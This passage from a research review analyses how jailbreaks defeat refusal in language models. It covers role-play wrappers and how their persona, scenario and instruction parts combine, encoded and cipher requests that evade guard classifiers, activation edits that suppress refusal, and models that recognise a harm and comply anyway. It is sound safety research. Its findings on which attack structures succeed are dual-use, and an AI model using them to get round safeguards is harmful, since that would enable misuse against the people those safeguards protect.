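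Even in Llama, the negative signal may not mean that the model judged the request harmless. The signal was negative at nearly every layer and strongest in the first few and last few. The first layers have done little processing of the prompt's overall meaning, so their negative values may partly reflect wording or punctuation. The harmful reference prompts were direct requests from AdvBench, while the harmless ones were ordinary chat conversations from UltraChat, so the signal may also be negative simply because PAIR's rewritten prompts look more like ordinary chat.

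### What returns during the answer

A jailbreak that hides the harm in the prompt may not hide it in the answer. For example, the model may have to decode a disguised request before answering it, and the answer then states the harmful content in plain words. *HARC* tested for this by computing two more directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of an answer:

$$v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{ref}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}.$$

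The first compares harmful answers with harmless ones, and the second compares refusals with harmful answers. The model would not normally produce the harmful answers, so the researchers obtained them by ablating its refusal direction.

The harmfulness and refusal signals were both strong during DAN and PAIR answers and weaker during CodeAttack answers. The researchers conclude that the model detects harmful content as it writes it, even if it did not detect the harm in the prompt. They argue that by then the prompt has already committed the model to answering.

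The harmfulness signal plausibly does return, but this may be only because the text has become explicit. Harmful answers contain harmful subject matter, so a direction that separates them from harmless answers may respond to the topic without reflecting any judgement about it.

The return of the refusal signal is harder to explain. The refusal direction is defined with harmful answers at its low end, so harmful answers to DAN and PAIR prompts should also score low. The researchers plotted each category at the token where its signal peaked, which favours high values. Ablation may also have changed the activations of the harmful answers they used as a reference. Ordinary harmful answers could then score higher on this direction without showing any real sign of refusal.

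The two signals also partly overlap during the answer. At layer 27, the response directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27 in Llama but 0.69 in Qwen. A harmful answer in Qwen could therefore raise the refusal score mainly because the two directions overlap.

He and colleagues tracked their probe and attention heads token by token in Llama-2 7B. In a DeepInception example, the refusal head's activation stayed low throughout, and the probe's readings resembled those for a harmless answer. This does not show that the model failed to detect the harm, because the probe probably measures refusal more than harm. In an AutoDAN example, the model began by refusing, with strong refusal readings, but the readings faded and it then gave harmful instructions. This shows that an attack can succeed after the model has started to refuse.

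### PAIR and the final common pathway

Some jailbreaks succeed without switching off the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, so that signal, although the obvious candidate, can't be the final step that all attacks share. In *HARC*'s PAIR results, the refusal signal was still active in successful attacks. This contradicts the paper's own summary of findings, which states that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt.

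He et al. found something similar in Llama-2 7B. When they applied the logit lens to a PAIR prompt, refusal words had a high probability from the middle layers through the last, and no words of agreement appeared. They describe such prompts as failing to deceive the model when it generates the first token.

The PAIR prompts in the analysis probably succeeded, even though PAIR's overall success rate on this model was 30%. The researchers used an automated judge to identify successful prompts and then checked them by hand. They also divided the jailbreaks they analysed into those that the model answered directly and those that it first refused and then answered. However, the paper does not give the outcome of the particular example it decodes.

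The two papers' results on PAIR seem to conflict. In one, the probe labels PAIR prompts harmful up to the final layer. In the other, PAIR prompts have a low harmfulness signal and an active refusal signal. The results are compatible if the probe was detecting the coming refusal rather than harmfulness, since both papers would then have found that PAIR leaves much of the refusal signal in place.

An attack could succeed despite that signal in at least three ways. In one, the signal makes the model begin its answer with a refusal, but the model then complies. A final common pathway would have to include whatever keeps the model refusing, which measurements at the end of the prompt would miss.

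Alternatively, a signal for agreement may outweigh the one for refusal. In Llama-2 7B, PAIR and GCG left the refusal head at full strength but raised the agreement head almost to its normal level for harmless requests. The common step could then be a shift in the balance between the two signals. This fits the GCG example better than the PAIR one. In the GCG example, "Sorry" and "Sure" were both among the likely first words, and words of agreement became much more probable in the last few layers. The PAIR example showed no such words.

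The third possibility is that some of the successful jailbreaks produced only mildly harmful answers. PAIR can remove much of the harm from a request while rewriting it. The example prompt in *JailbreakLens* asks about phone tracking as part of a thriller plot. A judge could count the answer as a success even if it gave little real help. A model might also answer such a prompt despite some refusal signal, even if the jailbreak did nothing to the refusal step.

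Coalson and Hong, however, found earlier that PAIR usually reduced alignment with the refusal direction. The two results could both be true, because a signal can fall considerably and still be well above its level for harmless prompts. Neither study measured the model's threshold for refusing, so it is unclear whether the remaining signal should have been enough to cause a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues provide another reason to doubt that this signal alone determines the model's answer. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. They report similar results for the refusal representation, which suggests that training can change a model's answers without changing either signal much. But fine-tuning alters the model's weights, so it may work differently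 from a jailbreak prompt.

The PAIR results are evidence against the simplest version of a final common pathway, in which every attack has to switch off one refusal signal before the answer begins. A common pathway could still run through the first few words of the answer or combine several signals. A more direct test would separate PAIR attacks that the model answered immediately from those it first refused, then track the harm and refusal signals through each answer. If the refusal signal were strong even before an immediate and clearly harmful answer, it could not be what determines whether the model refuses.

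### Rereading "harmfulness suppression"

Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks reduced similarity to a harmfulness direction, and concluded that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's perception of harm. The distinction between the two token positions also matters here, because their conclusion depends on whether that direction measured harm.

Researchers use the name "last instruction token" for slightly different positions. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues took the harmfulness direction at the end-of-instruction tag, a part of the chat template that follows the user's text. Zhao and colleagues found that the end of the template mainly encodes refusal. They cite Ball and colleagues among the studies that treated a direction from the end of the input as a measure of harmfulness.

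The "harmfulness suppression" may therefore be partly refusal suppression, as one would expect in a set of successful attacks. The direction can make models refuse harmless questions, but that doesn't show whether it represents harmfulness or refusal, because Zhao and colleagues got refusals from both of their directions. The reply inversion task could distinguish the two, but Ball and colleagues did not run such a test.

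The same doubt applies to their steering results. Corrections learned from one jailbreak type became weaker when the researchers removed the harmfulness direction from them. If that direction measured harm, this suggests that the corrections worked partly by restoring the model's recognition of harm. If it mostly measured refusal, the corrections may have restored refusal directly.

Ball and colleagues also tested an alternative direction averaged over the whole instruction, which should depend less on the closing tag. In most models, jailbreaks reduced this version less than the original, as we would expect if part of the original effect was a loss of refusal. But averaging could also weaken the measurement, because many tokens in a harmful request carry little information about harm. The remaining reductions are some evidence that certain jailbreaks do hide the harm from the model.

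This reinterpretation also has limits. Zhao and colleagues did not test Vicuna, MPT or Qwen1.5, which provided most of the steering results. In Llama-2, strong refusal signals appeared at the end of the template only in later layers, whereas Ball and colleagues computed their vectors in the middle layers. Their direction may therefore combine harm and refusal in proportions that vary between models.

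## Where does refusal fail in a role-play jailbreak?

Role-play jailbreaks help locate the failure because the harmful request can stay in plain words while the text around it changes. *HARC*'s results for DAN suggested that role-play leaves the model's harm signal in place and lowers its refusal signal. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the most controlled test of this. They compared the same requests with and without role-play, broke the role-play text into parts, and edited the model's activations to see which changes mattered.

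### Matched requests in four wrappers

The researchers tested Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. They paired each with a harmless request on the same topic and wrote four role-play wrappers, which present the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a red-team exercise (a simulated attack that tests an organisation's defences) or a historical case study. Both requests in a pair went into the same place in the same wrapper, so the two prompts differed only in the request.

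Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With it, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four wrappers.

The researchers then took the requests that a model had refused in plain form and split them by whether the wrapper reversed the refusal. Few refusals remained. In Llama on AdvBench, the academic wrapper reversed 453 refusals and left 4, while the historical wrapper reversed 393 and left 64. In Qwen3, no refusals remained.

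### Harm at the request and at the start of the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues measured activations at the request's own tokens and at the template tokens just before the answer. At each place, they subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. If $r$ is this contrast for plain prompts and $\delta$ is the contrast for wrapped prompts, the score is

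$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}\cos(\delta, r).$$

The score is 1 when the wrapped contrast is as strong as the plain one along the plain contrast's direction, and 0 when it has no component along that direction. For example, if the wrapped contrast is 30% as long as the plain one and their cosine similarity is 0.5, the score is 0.15.

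The researchers use "harmfulness retention" for the score at the request and "refusal transfer" for the score just before the answer. The table gives both scores for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

| Model | Retention, refusal reversed | Retention, refusal survived | Transfer, refusal reversed | Transfer, refusal survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
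| Gemma-2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

In role-play prompts, the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests stayed easy to tell apart at the request but became much more alike just before the answer, mostly because the difference between them shrank. In Llama, this difference had 99% of its length in plain prompts at the request, but about 29% just before the answer. Its direction also changed, with a cosine similarity to the plain-prompt direction of 0.81 at the request and 0.47 just before the answer.

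The model retained about as much of the harm signal at the request whether or not it still refused, so the strength of that signal did not determine the outcome. This fits suppression of refusal better than suppression of harm recognition. However, part of the high retention is guaranteed, because each wrapper puts some of its instructions after the request, where they cannot affect the request's tokens.

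The low transfer is partly due to the selection problem described earlier. When a wrapper gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, only the plain contrast includes the difference between refusing and answering.

The choice of contrast and the inclusion of very small groups probably don't explain the gap in transfer between reversed and surviving refusals. The gap remained when both groups used the same plain contrast and very small groups were excluded. Different system prompts can't fully explain the gap either, because Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern.

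The pattern also appeared in a larger model, Llama-3.1 70B, and with role-play prompts that another language model had written. In the 70B model, the red-team wrapper raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 2.5% to 34.2%. For the successful attacks, retention was 0.74 and transfer was 0.07. With the automatically written prompts, retention was 0.88 to 0.94 and transfer was 0.05 to 0.09 in the three smaller models tested.

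### Restoring the missing contrast

To test whether the activations just before the answer affect refusal, the researchers added the missing part of the contrast to wrapped harmful prompts at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r - \delta).$$

This repair raised refusal to 100% in Llama for all four wrappers on both benchmarks. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the best settings gave refusal rates between 71.1% and 100%. Qwen3 was less consistent. On AdvBench, its refusal rate rose by 100 percentage points for the historical wrapper but by only 0.2 for the military one.

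The researchers also removed the plain contrast from plain harmful prompts. With the best settings, Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 stopped refusing 55.5% to 96.8% of the requests they had previously refused. The same edit lowered Qwen3's refusal rate on AdvBench by at most 6.4 percentage points.

These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and the researchers tested each repair on the same requests they had used to compute it. In the three older models, the best repairs also used 1.5 to 3 times the missing contrast, more than is needed to restore the average difference. The results show that refusal depends on activations at this point, but not that the edit reversed the wrapper's effect, because the added contrast may simply push the model to refuse.

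### How the parts of a wrapper work together

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. The persona gives the model a role and an assignment, the scenario places the request in a situation, and the closing instructions set the task, rules and form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations of these parts under the same system-message policy. The table shows the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both benchmarks and all four wrappers. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

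| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No part had much effect alone, but any two together had a large effect. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points.

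The parts could reinforce one another in this way even if they act separately inside the model. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 2, and a plain request produces a signal of 4. If the scenario and the closing instructions each subtract 1.5, either one alone leaves a signal of 2.5, and the model still refuses. Both together leave a signal of 1, so the model answers.

A threshold would also help explain why the combined effect depended on whether a persona was present. Together, the scenario and closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 35.0 points more than the sum of their separate effects without a persona, but by 9.2 points less than that sum with one. The persona may already bring many requests close to the threshold, so that adding either part is enough to cross it and adding the other has less effect.

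These two interaction figures are uncertain because the automated judge marked about 16% of the responses as ambiguous. In the worst case, relabeling those responses could reverse the sign of either figure. The increases of 38.4 and 53.7 points would shrink but remain positive.

The researchers also edited the activations just before the answer, shifting them towards their average in prompts without the scenario or in prompts without the closing instructions. They computed the shifts on one set of requests and tested them on another. In prompts without a persona, the scenario edit reduced harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model, and the closing-instructions edit reduced it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. In prompts with a persona, the effects varied much more, and some were close to zero.

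The scenario edit also made Llama and Gemma refuse far more harmless requests. The closing-instructions edit was more selective in Llama, raising refusals of harmful requests by 33.1 points and refusals of harmless ones by only about 3.

### Different sites for different parts

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the components that carry these effects in Llama-3.1 8B, using the red-team wrapper without its persona. They ran each harmful request with both the scenario and the closing instructions, and again with one of the two missing. They copied a component's output from the shorter prompt into the longer one, at the template tokens just before the answer. The table shows how this changed harmful compliance in a first screening on 128 requests.

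| Component replaced | Output from prompt without scenario | Output from prompt without closing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 10 | −5.5 points | −33.6 points |
| Attention, layer 12 | −23.4 points | −25.8 points |
| MLP, layer 13 | −23.4 points | −6.2 points |
| Attention, layer 15 | −35.9 points | +23.4 points |

The scenario and the closing instructions had different influential components, although attention at layer 12 mattered for both. At layer 15, undoing the scenario's effect on attention reduced harmful compliance, but undoing the closing instructions' effect increased it. A single role-play prompt may therefore act at several sites.

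The researchers narrowed the search to individual attention heads and tested their choices on 258 more requests. Replacing three heads at layer 15 to undo the scenario's effect reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points. Replacing all the attention at that layer reduced it by only 37.2 points, so some of the other heads probably had the opposite effect. For the closing instructions, replacing the MLP at layer 10 reduced harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing three heads at layer 12 reduced it by 29.5 points.

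Replacing random groups of heads did not reduce harmful compliance, except for one group that included one of the three selected heads at layer 15. However, at least 230 of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced where the researchers looked.

Copying outputs the other way had smaller effects. Copying the layer-15 heads' outputs from the full prompt into the prompt without the scenario raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points. Copying the layer-12 heads' outputs into the prompt without the closing instructions raised it by only 1.2 points. Changing these heads can help restore refusal, but changing them alone does not reproduce most of the jailbreak.

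The replacements barely changed refusals of harmless requests, but this was a weak test. Before any edit, only 14.3% of the answers to those requests were useful, and the judge labelled 31.4% of them harmful. Either the wrapper led the model to give unsafe answers to harmless requests, or the judge mislabelled many answers. The researchers also didn't independently check that the requests they wrote as harmless were suitable controls.

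It is unclear what the selected heads respond to. The researchers tested whether the layer-15 heads distinguish an instruction to carry out an activity from an instruction to analyse it. The model refused every request to carry out a harmful activity but often gave harmful answers when asked to analyse one. Copying the heads' outputs from the first kind of prompt into the second reduced harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But copying them between two differently worded requests for analysis also lowered compliance by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25.0 in another, so the heads may respond partly to wording.

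The researchers also found no pathway between the components. If the MLP at layer 10 worked through the three heads at layer 12, holding those heads at their original outputs should have weakened the effect of replacing the MLP. On a set of 32 requests, replacing the MLP reduced harmful compliance by 40.6 points whether or not the heads were held. Replacing the MLP and the heads together reduced it by 53.1 points. Both can influence the answer, but it is not known how, or whether they act through the contrast that refusal transfer measures.

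### Does the persona block refusal later?

Chowdhury and colleagues found influential sites between layers 10 and 15 but did not screen layers 16 to 26. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argue that a persona can block refusal later, after the model has computed it. They added a vector for a compliant persona to Llama-3.1 8B at layer 20, which reduced refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. But only 42.2% of the outputs were real compliance, and most of the others were incoherent or otherwise degenerate.

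Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%. This is weak evidence for a late block, because Zhong and Li had added the direction at the same layer, so removing it largely cancelled the addition. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, and this restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%.

The experiment shows that a persona vector can suppress refusal late in the model, but it doesn't show that role-play prompts suppress it there too. A prompt can affect the computation from the first layer, while an edit at layer 20 can only affect it from that layer onwards.

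Restoring refusal may not undo everything a role-play prompt changes. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a role-play attack on Falcon-Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. Amplifying the refusal direction at one layer left the attack success rate at 38.0%, removing a separate persona direction left it at 79.5%, and doing both left it at 17.5%. In Mistral 7B, which uses attention, doing both reduced the rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%.

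### Models that recognise the risk and comply

In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 80 characters, from heroes to villains, and five harmful tasks for each character. Four of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. When these four played villains, their reasoning mentioned the risk in 54.1% to 92.9% of cases.

The highest figure came from GPT-OSS-20B, which mostly abandoned the role instead of complying in character. The mismatch is clearer in Qwen3-32B, which complied in 86% of the villain cases and recognised the risk in 66.0%, and in DeepSeek-V3.2, which complied in 84% and recognised it in 63.6%. Even with the least possible overlap, each model's reasoning must have recognised the risk in more than half of its successful jailbreaks.

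The same figures also imply that the reasoning mentioned the risk in at most about 77% of successful jailbreaks. This conflicts with the paper's claim that the reasoning identified the harm and then justified complying in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks. The 92% probably includes cases where the reasoning justified complying without mentioning a risk. The usual justification was that the answer had to stay true to the character.

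Qin and colleagues caution that reasoning text is a proxy for the model's internal state. A judge shown only the reasoning correctly predicted whether the model would comply 93.5% of the time, but this doesn't show that recognising the risk or justifying compliance helped produce the answer.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that reasoning did not protect Qwen3 14B from their wrappers either. With reasoning on, the model gave harmful answers to 91.1% of wrapped AdvBench requests and 87.9% of wrapped HarmBench requests. They measured its activations before the reasoning began, so their scores can't show whether the refusal signal returned while the model reasoned.

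Compliance also depended heavily on the character. Qwen3-32B complied with 58% of the tasks without a character and, in full role-play scenes, with 16% as a hero and 86% as a villain. Taking on a role therefore does not in itself weaken refusal. The tasks already used persuasion, which may explain the high rate without a character. This also means that the experiment mixed two jailbreak families.

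To test a defence based on these findings, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 180 examples that rejected staying in character as a reason to comply. The attack success rate on new cases fell from 25.8% to 8.6%. This is only weak support for their explanation, because RealSafe-R1, a model trained on general safety reasoning, had a lower rate of 5.0%.

The gap between recognising harm and refusing also appears outside role-play. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often models could identify a harm but still gave guidance when someone presented the task as operational. The rate ranged from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance.

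## Do encoded requests fail at an earlier step?

To refuse an encoded request, a model has to decode it, recognize that it is harmful, and then decline. A model that fails to decode the request can't give a useful harmful answer. A successful encoding attack must therefore disrupt recognition or refusal, or delay decoding until the model has begun to answer.

Mismatched generalisation is the idea that models can read text their safety training rarely covered. It suggests that encoded requests fail at the second step, because a model may understand the request without producing the signal that safety training attached to harmful plain text. The attack works only if the activations for Base64 and plain text still differ somewhere after the model has read the request, but that difference could also be in the link between registering harm and refusing.

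If encodings do block the second step while role-play mostly leaves it intact, the two families don't share a cause.

### Base64 in 2023

Wei and colleagues tried encoding the request, the answer, or both. The table shows how often each of three models, all long superseded, gave an on-topic answer.

| Text in Base64 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer | 34% | 38% | 3% |
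| Request only | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer only | 6% | 3% | 0% |

With both parts in Base64, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were neither refusals nor on-topic answers, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. It was not safer than the other models. Wei and colleagues concluded that some vulnerabilities appear only in larger models.

When only the request was in Base64 (the middle row), GPT-4 refused 88% of the time and Claude 97%, which is hard to explain if Base64 simply hides the harm from the models. Wei and colleagues infer that the partly decoded start of the answer guides refusal. Alternatively, safety training may have taught the models to refuse in ordinary words but not in Base64, which would be a failure at the third step.

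The models might also have refused because of the format. Wei and colleagues included only one harmless control prompt for each attack, which is too few to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests in Base64.

### The model has to read the encoding

Suppose a model decodes a share $d$ of encoded requests and refuses a share $s$ of those it decodes. If it answers the rest, the attack success rate is

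$$\mathrm{ASR} = d\,(1-s).$$

A model that decodes 40% of requests and refuses half of those has an attack success rate of 20%. A stronger model that decodes 90% and refuses two-thirds of those has a rate of 30%, even though it refuses a larger share of the requests it decodes. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model often fails to decode the requests.

Many small open-weight models can't decode common encodings. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that none of the models it tested could decode ROT13 and that Llama-3.1 8B also couldn't decode Base64. Most interpretability research uses models of about this size, which helps explain why studies often drop encoded attacks, as Ball and colleagues did with Base64 and ROT13.

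Frontier models read encoded text much better. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on Claude models ranging from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. These figures use the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak and question set, so they estimate how much accuracy a persistent attacker could retain.

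Ciphers accounted for much of the difference between models. Role-play and prompt injection reduced accuracy only slightly in models stronger than Haiku, while the loss from complex ciphers shrank more gradually as models became more capable. In transcripts from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79), so the weaker models' losses came largely from failures at the first step, decoding.

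Encoding can still affect the answer after the model has decoded the question. Across all models and jailbreaks, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult reasoning, and by 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling biology facts. The study measured answer quality, not refusal, so it doesn't show whether the models would have detected the harm in a harmful request.

### Refusals that ignore the request

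Some current models refuse encoded requests. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that reply in the cipher that they can't help, which suggests that all three steps can work on encrypted text. But models refused only when the cipher was easy enough, changing just a few letters, and the threshold differed between models.

A refusal doesn't prove that the model detected the harm. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes to four small open-weight models. They replaced some letters with homoglyphs, which are lookalikes from another alphabet, and added a template announcing the encoding. They also tested the template with ordinary text. The table shows the share of harmful and harmless requests that each model refused.

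| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless | Template only: harmful / harmless | Homoglyphs: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

Llama refused nearly every request in this format, and the template alone caused most of those refusals, so its high refusal rate is not evidence about the second step. Qwen still refused far more harmful requests than harmless ones, so it must have detected much of the harm despite the encoding.

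All four models could read the homoglyphs, but a refusal doesn't show that a model understood the request. Mistral couldn't decode requests in mathematical bold letters, another encoding in the study, and the automated judge counted all its responses to them as refusals. The judge also counted irrelevant answers and mere repetitions as refusals. Excluding the repetitions changed the homoglyph results only slightly.

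The researchers then followed Tülu 3 through its published training stages. From the first stage to the last, the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 with homoglyphs. Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. Mismatched generalisation may therefore be a matter of degree, since the later training carried over to encoded text but left the gap there about 34 points smaller than in plain text.

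### Decoding silently or in writing

A model can decode an easy encoding while it reads the prompt, without writing out the result. With a harder one, it may first write out the decoded request in its reasoning or answer, and the harm may become readable only then.

A measurement taken only at the end of the prompt can't show whether the encoding prevents the model from detecting harm or only delays detection until the answer. *HARC*'s CodeAttack results fit a delay, because the harm signal rose during the answer. The 2023 Base64 results also fit a delay, because GPT-4 and Claude complied more often when the answer had to be in Base64 too, which meant it didn't need to contain any plain words.

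Researchers can also test decoding separately from answering. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) does this by comparing how well a model decrypts harmless and harmful text:

$$\Delta = \text{performance on harmless text} - \text{performance on harmful text}.$$

If a model decrypts harmless text more accurately than harmful text, and the two are equally hard to decrypt, the gap suggests that safety training interferes with decoding. A model that decrypts both equally well but answers the harmful request has failed at a later step.

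### Decoding before the safety check

If an ordinary safety check works once something else has decoded the request, then decoding was the missing step. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with vision-language models. Its defence asks the model under attack to transcribe any text in an image and restate the request in plain words. A guard, which is a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests, then checks the restatement. The paper tested five guards against eleven disguises. Six put the request in an image, and the other five were text encodings, including Base64, formal logic and code.

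Four of the guards read only text, so they never received the requests in the images. The paper reports that they blocked none of these attacks, although one run shows a 9% block rate for WildGuard, one of the four. Giving them a transcript raised the block rate by 69 to 84 percentage points. The rate for the fifth guard, which could already read images, rose by only 17 points. This suggests that the text-only guards could recognise the harm but had missed it because they couldn't read the request.

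Restating the request then reduced this gain. WildGuard blocked 92% of the image attacks when given the raw transcript but about 69% when given the restatement, which kept fewer of the original words.

The guards missed requests disguised as code for a different reason. They received all of the text but blocked only 43.4% of harmful requests in code form, compared with 97.4% of the same requests in plain text. Llama Guard 3 was the exception, blocking 94% in both forms, but it also flagged 61% of harmless requests in code form. In a separate test, *BreakFun* (2025) found that the newer Llama Guard 4 flagged 63% of harmful requests disguised as code and no harmless ones.

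The guards still blocked only 18% to 27% of the code requests after the model had decoded and restated them. The guards blocked nearly all plain harmful requests, so the restatements probably left out what made the code requests harmful. The model may have described the coding task instead of its purpose.

These results concern failures in the guards rather than in the models under attack. Without a guard, at least one of the eleven disguises worked for 89% of requests to one model and 94% to the other. The same models could often transcribe or restate a request clearly enough for a guard to block it. So they could carry out the first step when asked, but the experiment doesn't show whether they recognized the harm when they answered the original prompt.

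Decoding requests before the guard checked them provided limited protection. Even with the best combination of guard and decoding, at least one disguise still worked on 68% of requests in the first model and 70% in the second. Checking both the original and decoded text lowered this rate to 43–69%, depending on the guard and model, but with most guards it also raised refusals of borderline harmless requests to 83–91%.

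### Measurements inside the model

Very few studies measure activations on encoded requests, and there is especially little direct evidence on Base64 and leetspeak. Researchers have studied disguises involving code slightly more. *HARC* tests CodeAttack, and *SpecCloak* (2026) examines refusal-related representations when a harmful coding request is written as an engineering specification.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on ciphers. The researchers trained a probe to detect harmful content in plain text, mainly about chemical and biological weapons, and applied it unchanged to text in five ciphers. They report its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one.

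Llama-3.1 8B could not initially read the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC on them was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even that small advantage may not reflect decoding, because request length alone gave an AUROC of 65% in a different set of requests that Zhang, Xu and colleagues used. After He, Sel and colleagues fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the probe's AUROC rose to as much as 98.85%, close to its 99.90% on plain text.

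So once a model can read a cipher, harmful content can produce much the same signal as in plain text, which is evidence against the idea that encodings always block the second step. But the model learned these ciphers through fine-tuning, whereas a jailbreak usually relies on an encoding the model already knows. The probe was also applied to whole exchanges, including the answers, so its results can't show what the model registered before it began to answer. The probe may have responded partly to the subject matter, since the paper reports that such probes raise false alarms on harmless text with technical terms.

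In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish failures at the second step from failures at the third in two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained probes on plain requests and applied them to 19 encodings, reading activations at the two token positions that Zhao and colleagues associate with harm and refusal. If the probe detected harm but the guard judged the request safe, the failure would seem to lie at the third step.

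In their first analysis, one simple substitution cipher appeared to be a clear case of this. The probe detected harm in 77% of harmful requests written in the cipher, although Llama Guard blocked none of them. But the language model underlying the guard couldn't decode the cipher, so the probe was probably responding to surface features. Under a standard significance test, 17 of the 19 encodings had counted as measurable in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard. Controls for length, undecodable text and requests the probe had already seen reduced these counts to 3 and 4.

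Both guards still failed to act on detected harm in one case, when the text had invisible characters between its letters. The probe detected harm in about 8 of every 100 harmful requests that Llama Guard passed as safe, and in about 7 of every 100 that WildGuard passed.

Both figures are shares of all the harmful requests in that encoding, and the guards blocked most of those requests. On genuine ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 requests in 100, and the probe gave no usable reading. It is therefore unknown whether the guards failed to detect the harm or detected it without blocking the request.

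## Does a predictor of success trained on some families work on a new one?

A probe can predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, rather than whether a request is harmful. If all families work the same way, a probe trained on some should also predict success in a new one. Kirch and colleagues found that this often fails, which is the main evidence that different jailbreaks have distinct mechanisms.

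### Predicting success from the end of the prompt

The study applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and also tested the unmodified requests, for a total of 10,800 prompts. The methods included role-play, forced openings, encodings, GCG, AutoDAN and prompts containing five example dialogues. An automated grader labelled each answer by whether it fulfilled the harmful request, so the labels record success, not attack type.

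The 2024 version of the study covers only Gemma 7B. The 2025 version adds four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In both, the probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Besides a linear probe, the researchers trained an MLP probe with a hidden layer of eight units, which can respond to combinations of features that a weighted sum can't capture. In the 2025 version, they also tried a small transformer as a probe, and their main probes used the average activation over all layers.

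The 2025 probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in Gemma and Qwen2.5 when the training and test data included every method, with equal numbers of successes and failures overall. The researchers then left the most successful methods out of the training data, one at a time, and tested the probe on the omitted method. The table shows the average accuracy on held-out methods and how often the attacks worked.

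| Model | Linear probe | Transformer probe | MLP probe | Median attack success | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47% | 61% | 52% | 4% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 56% | 55% | 4% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 64% | 62% | 55% | 2% | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 76% | 74% | 26% | over 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 48% | 51% | 10% | over 60% |

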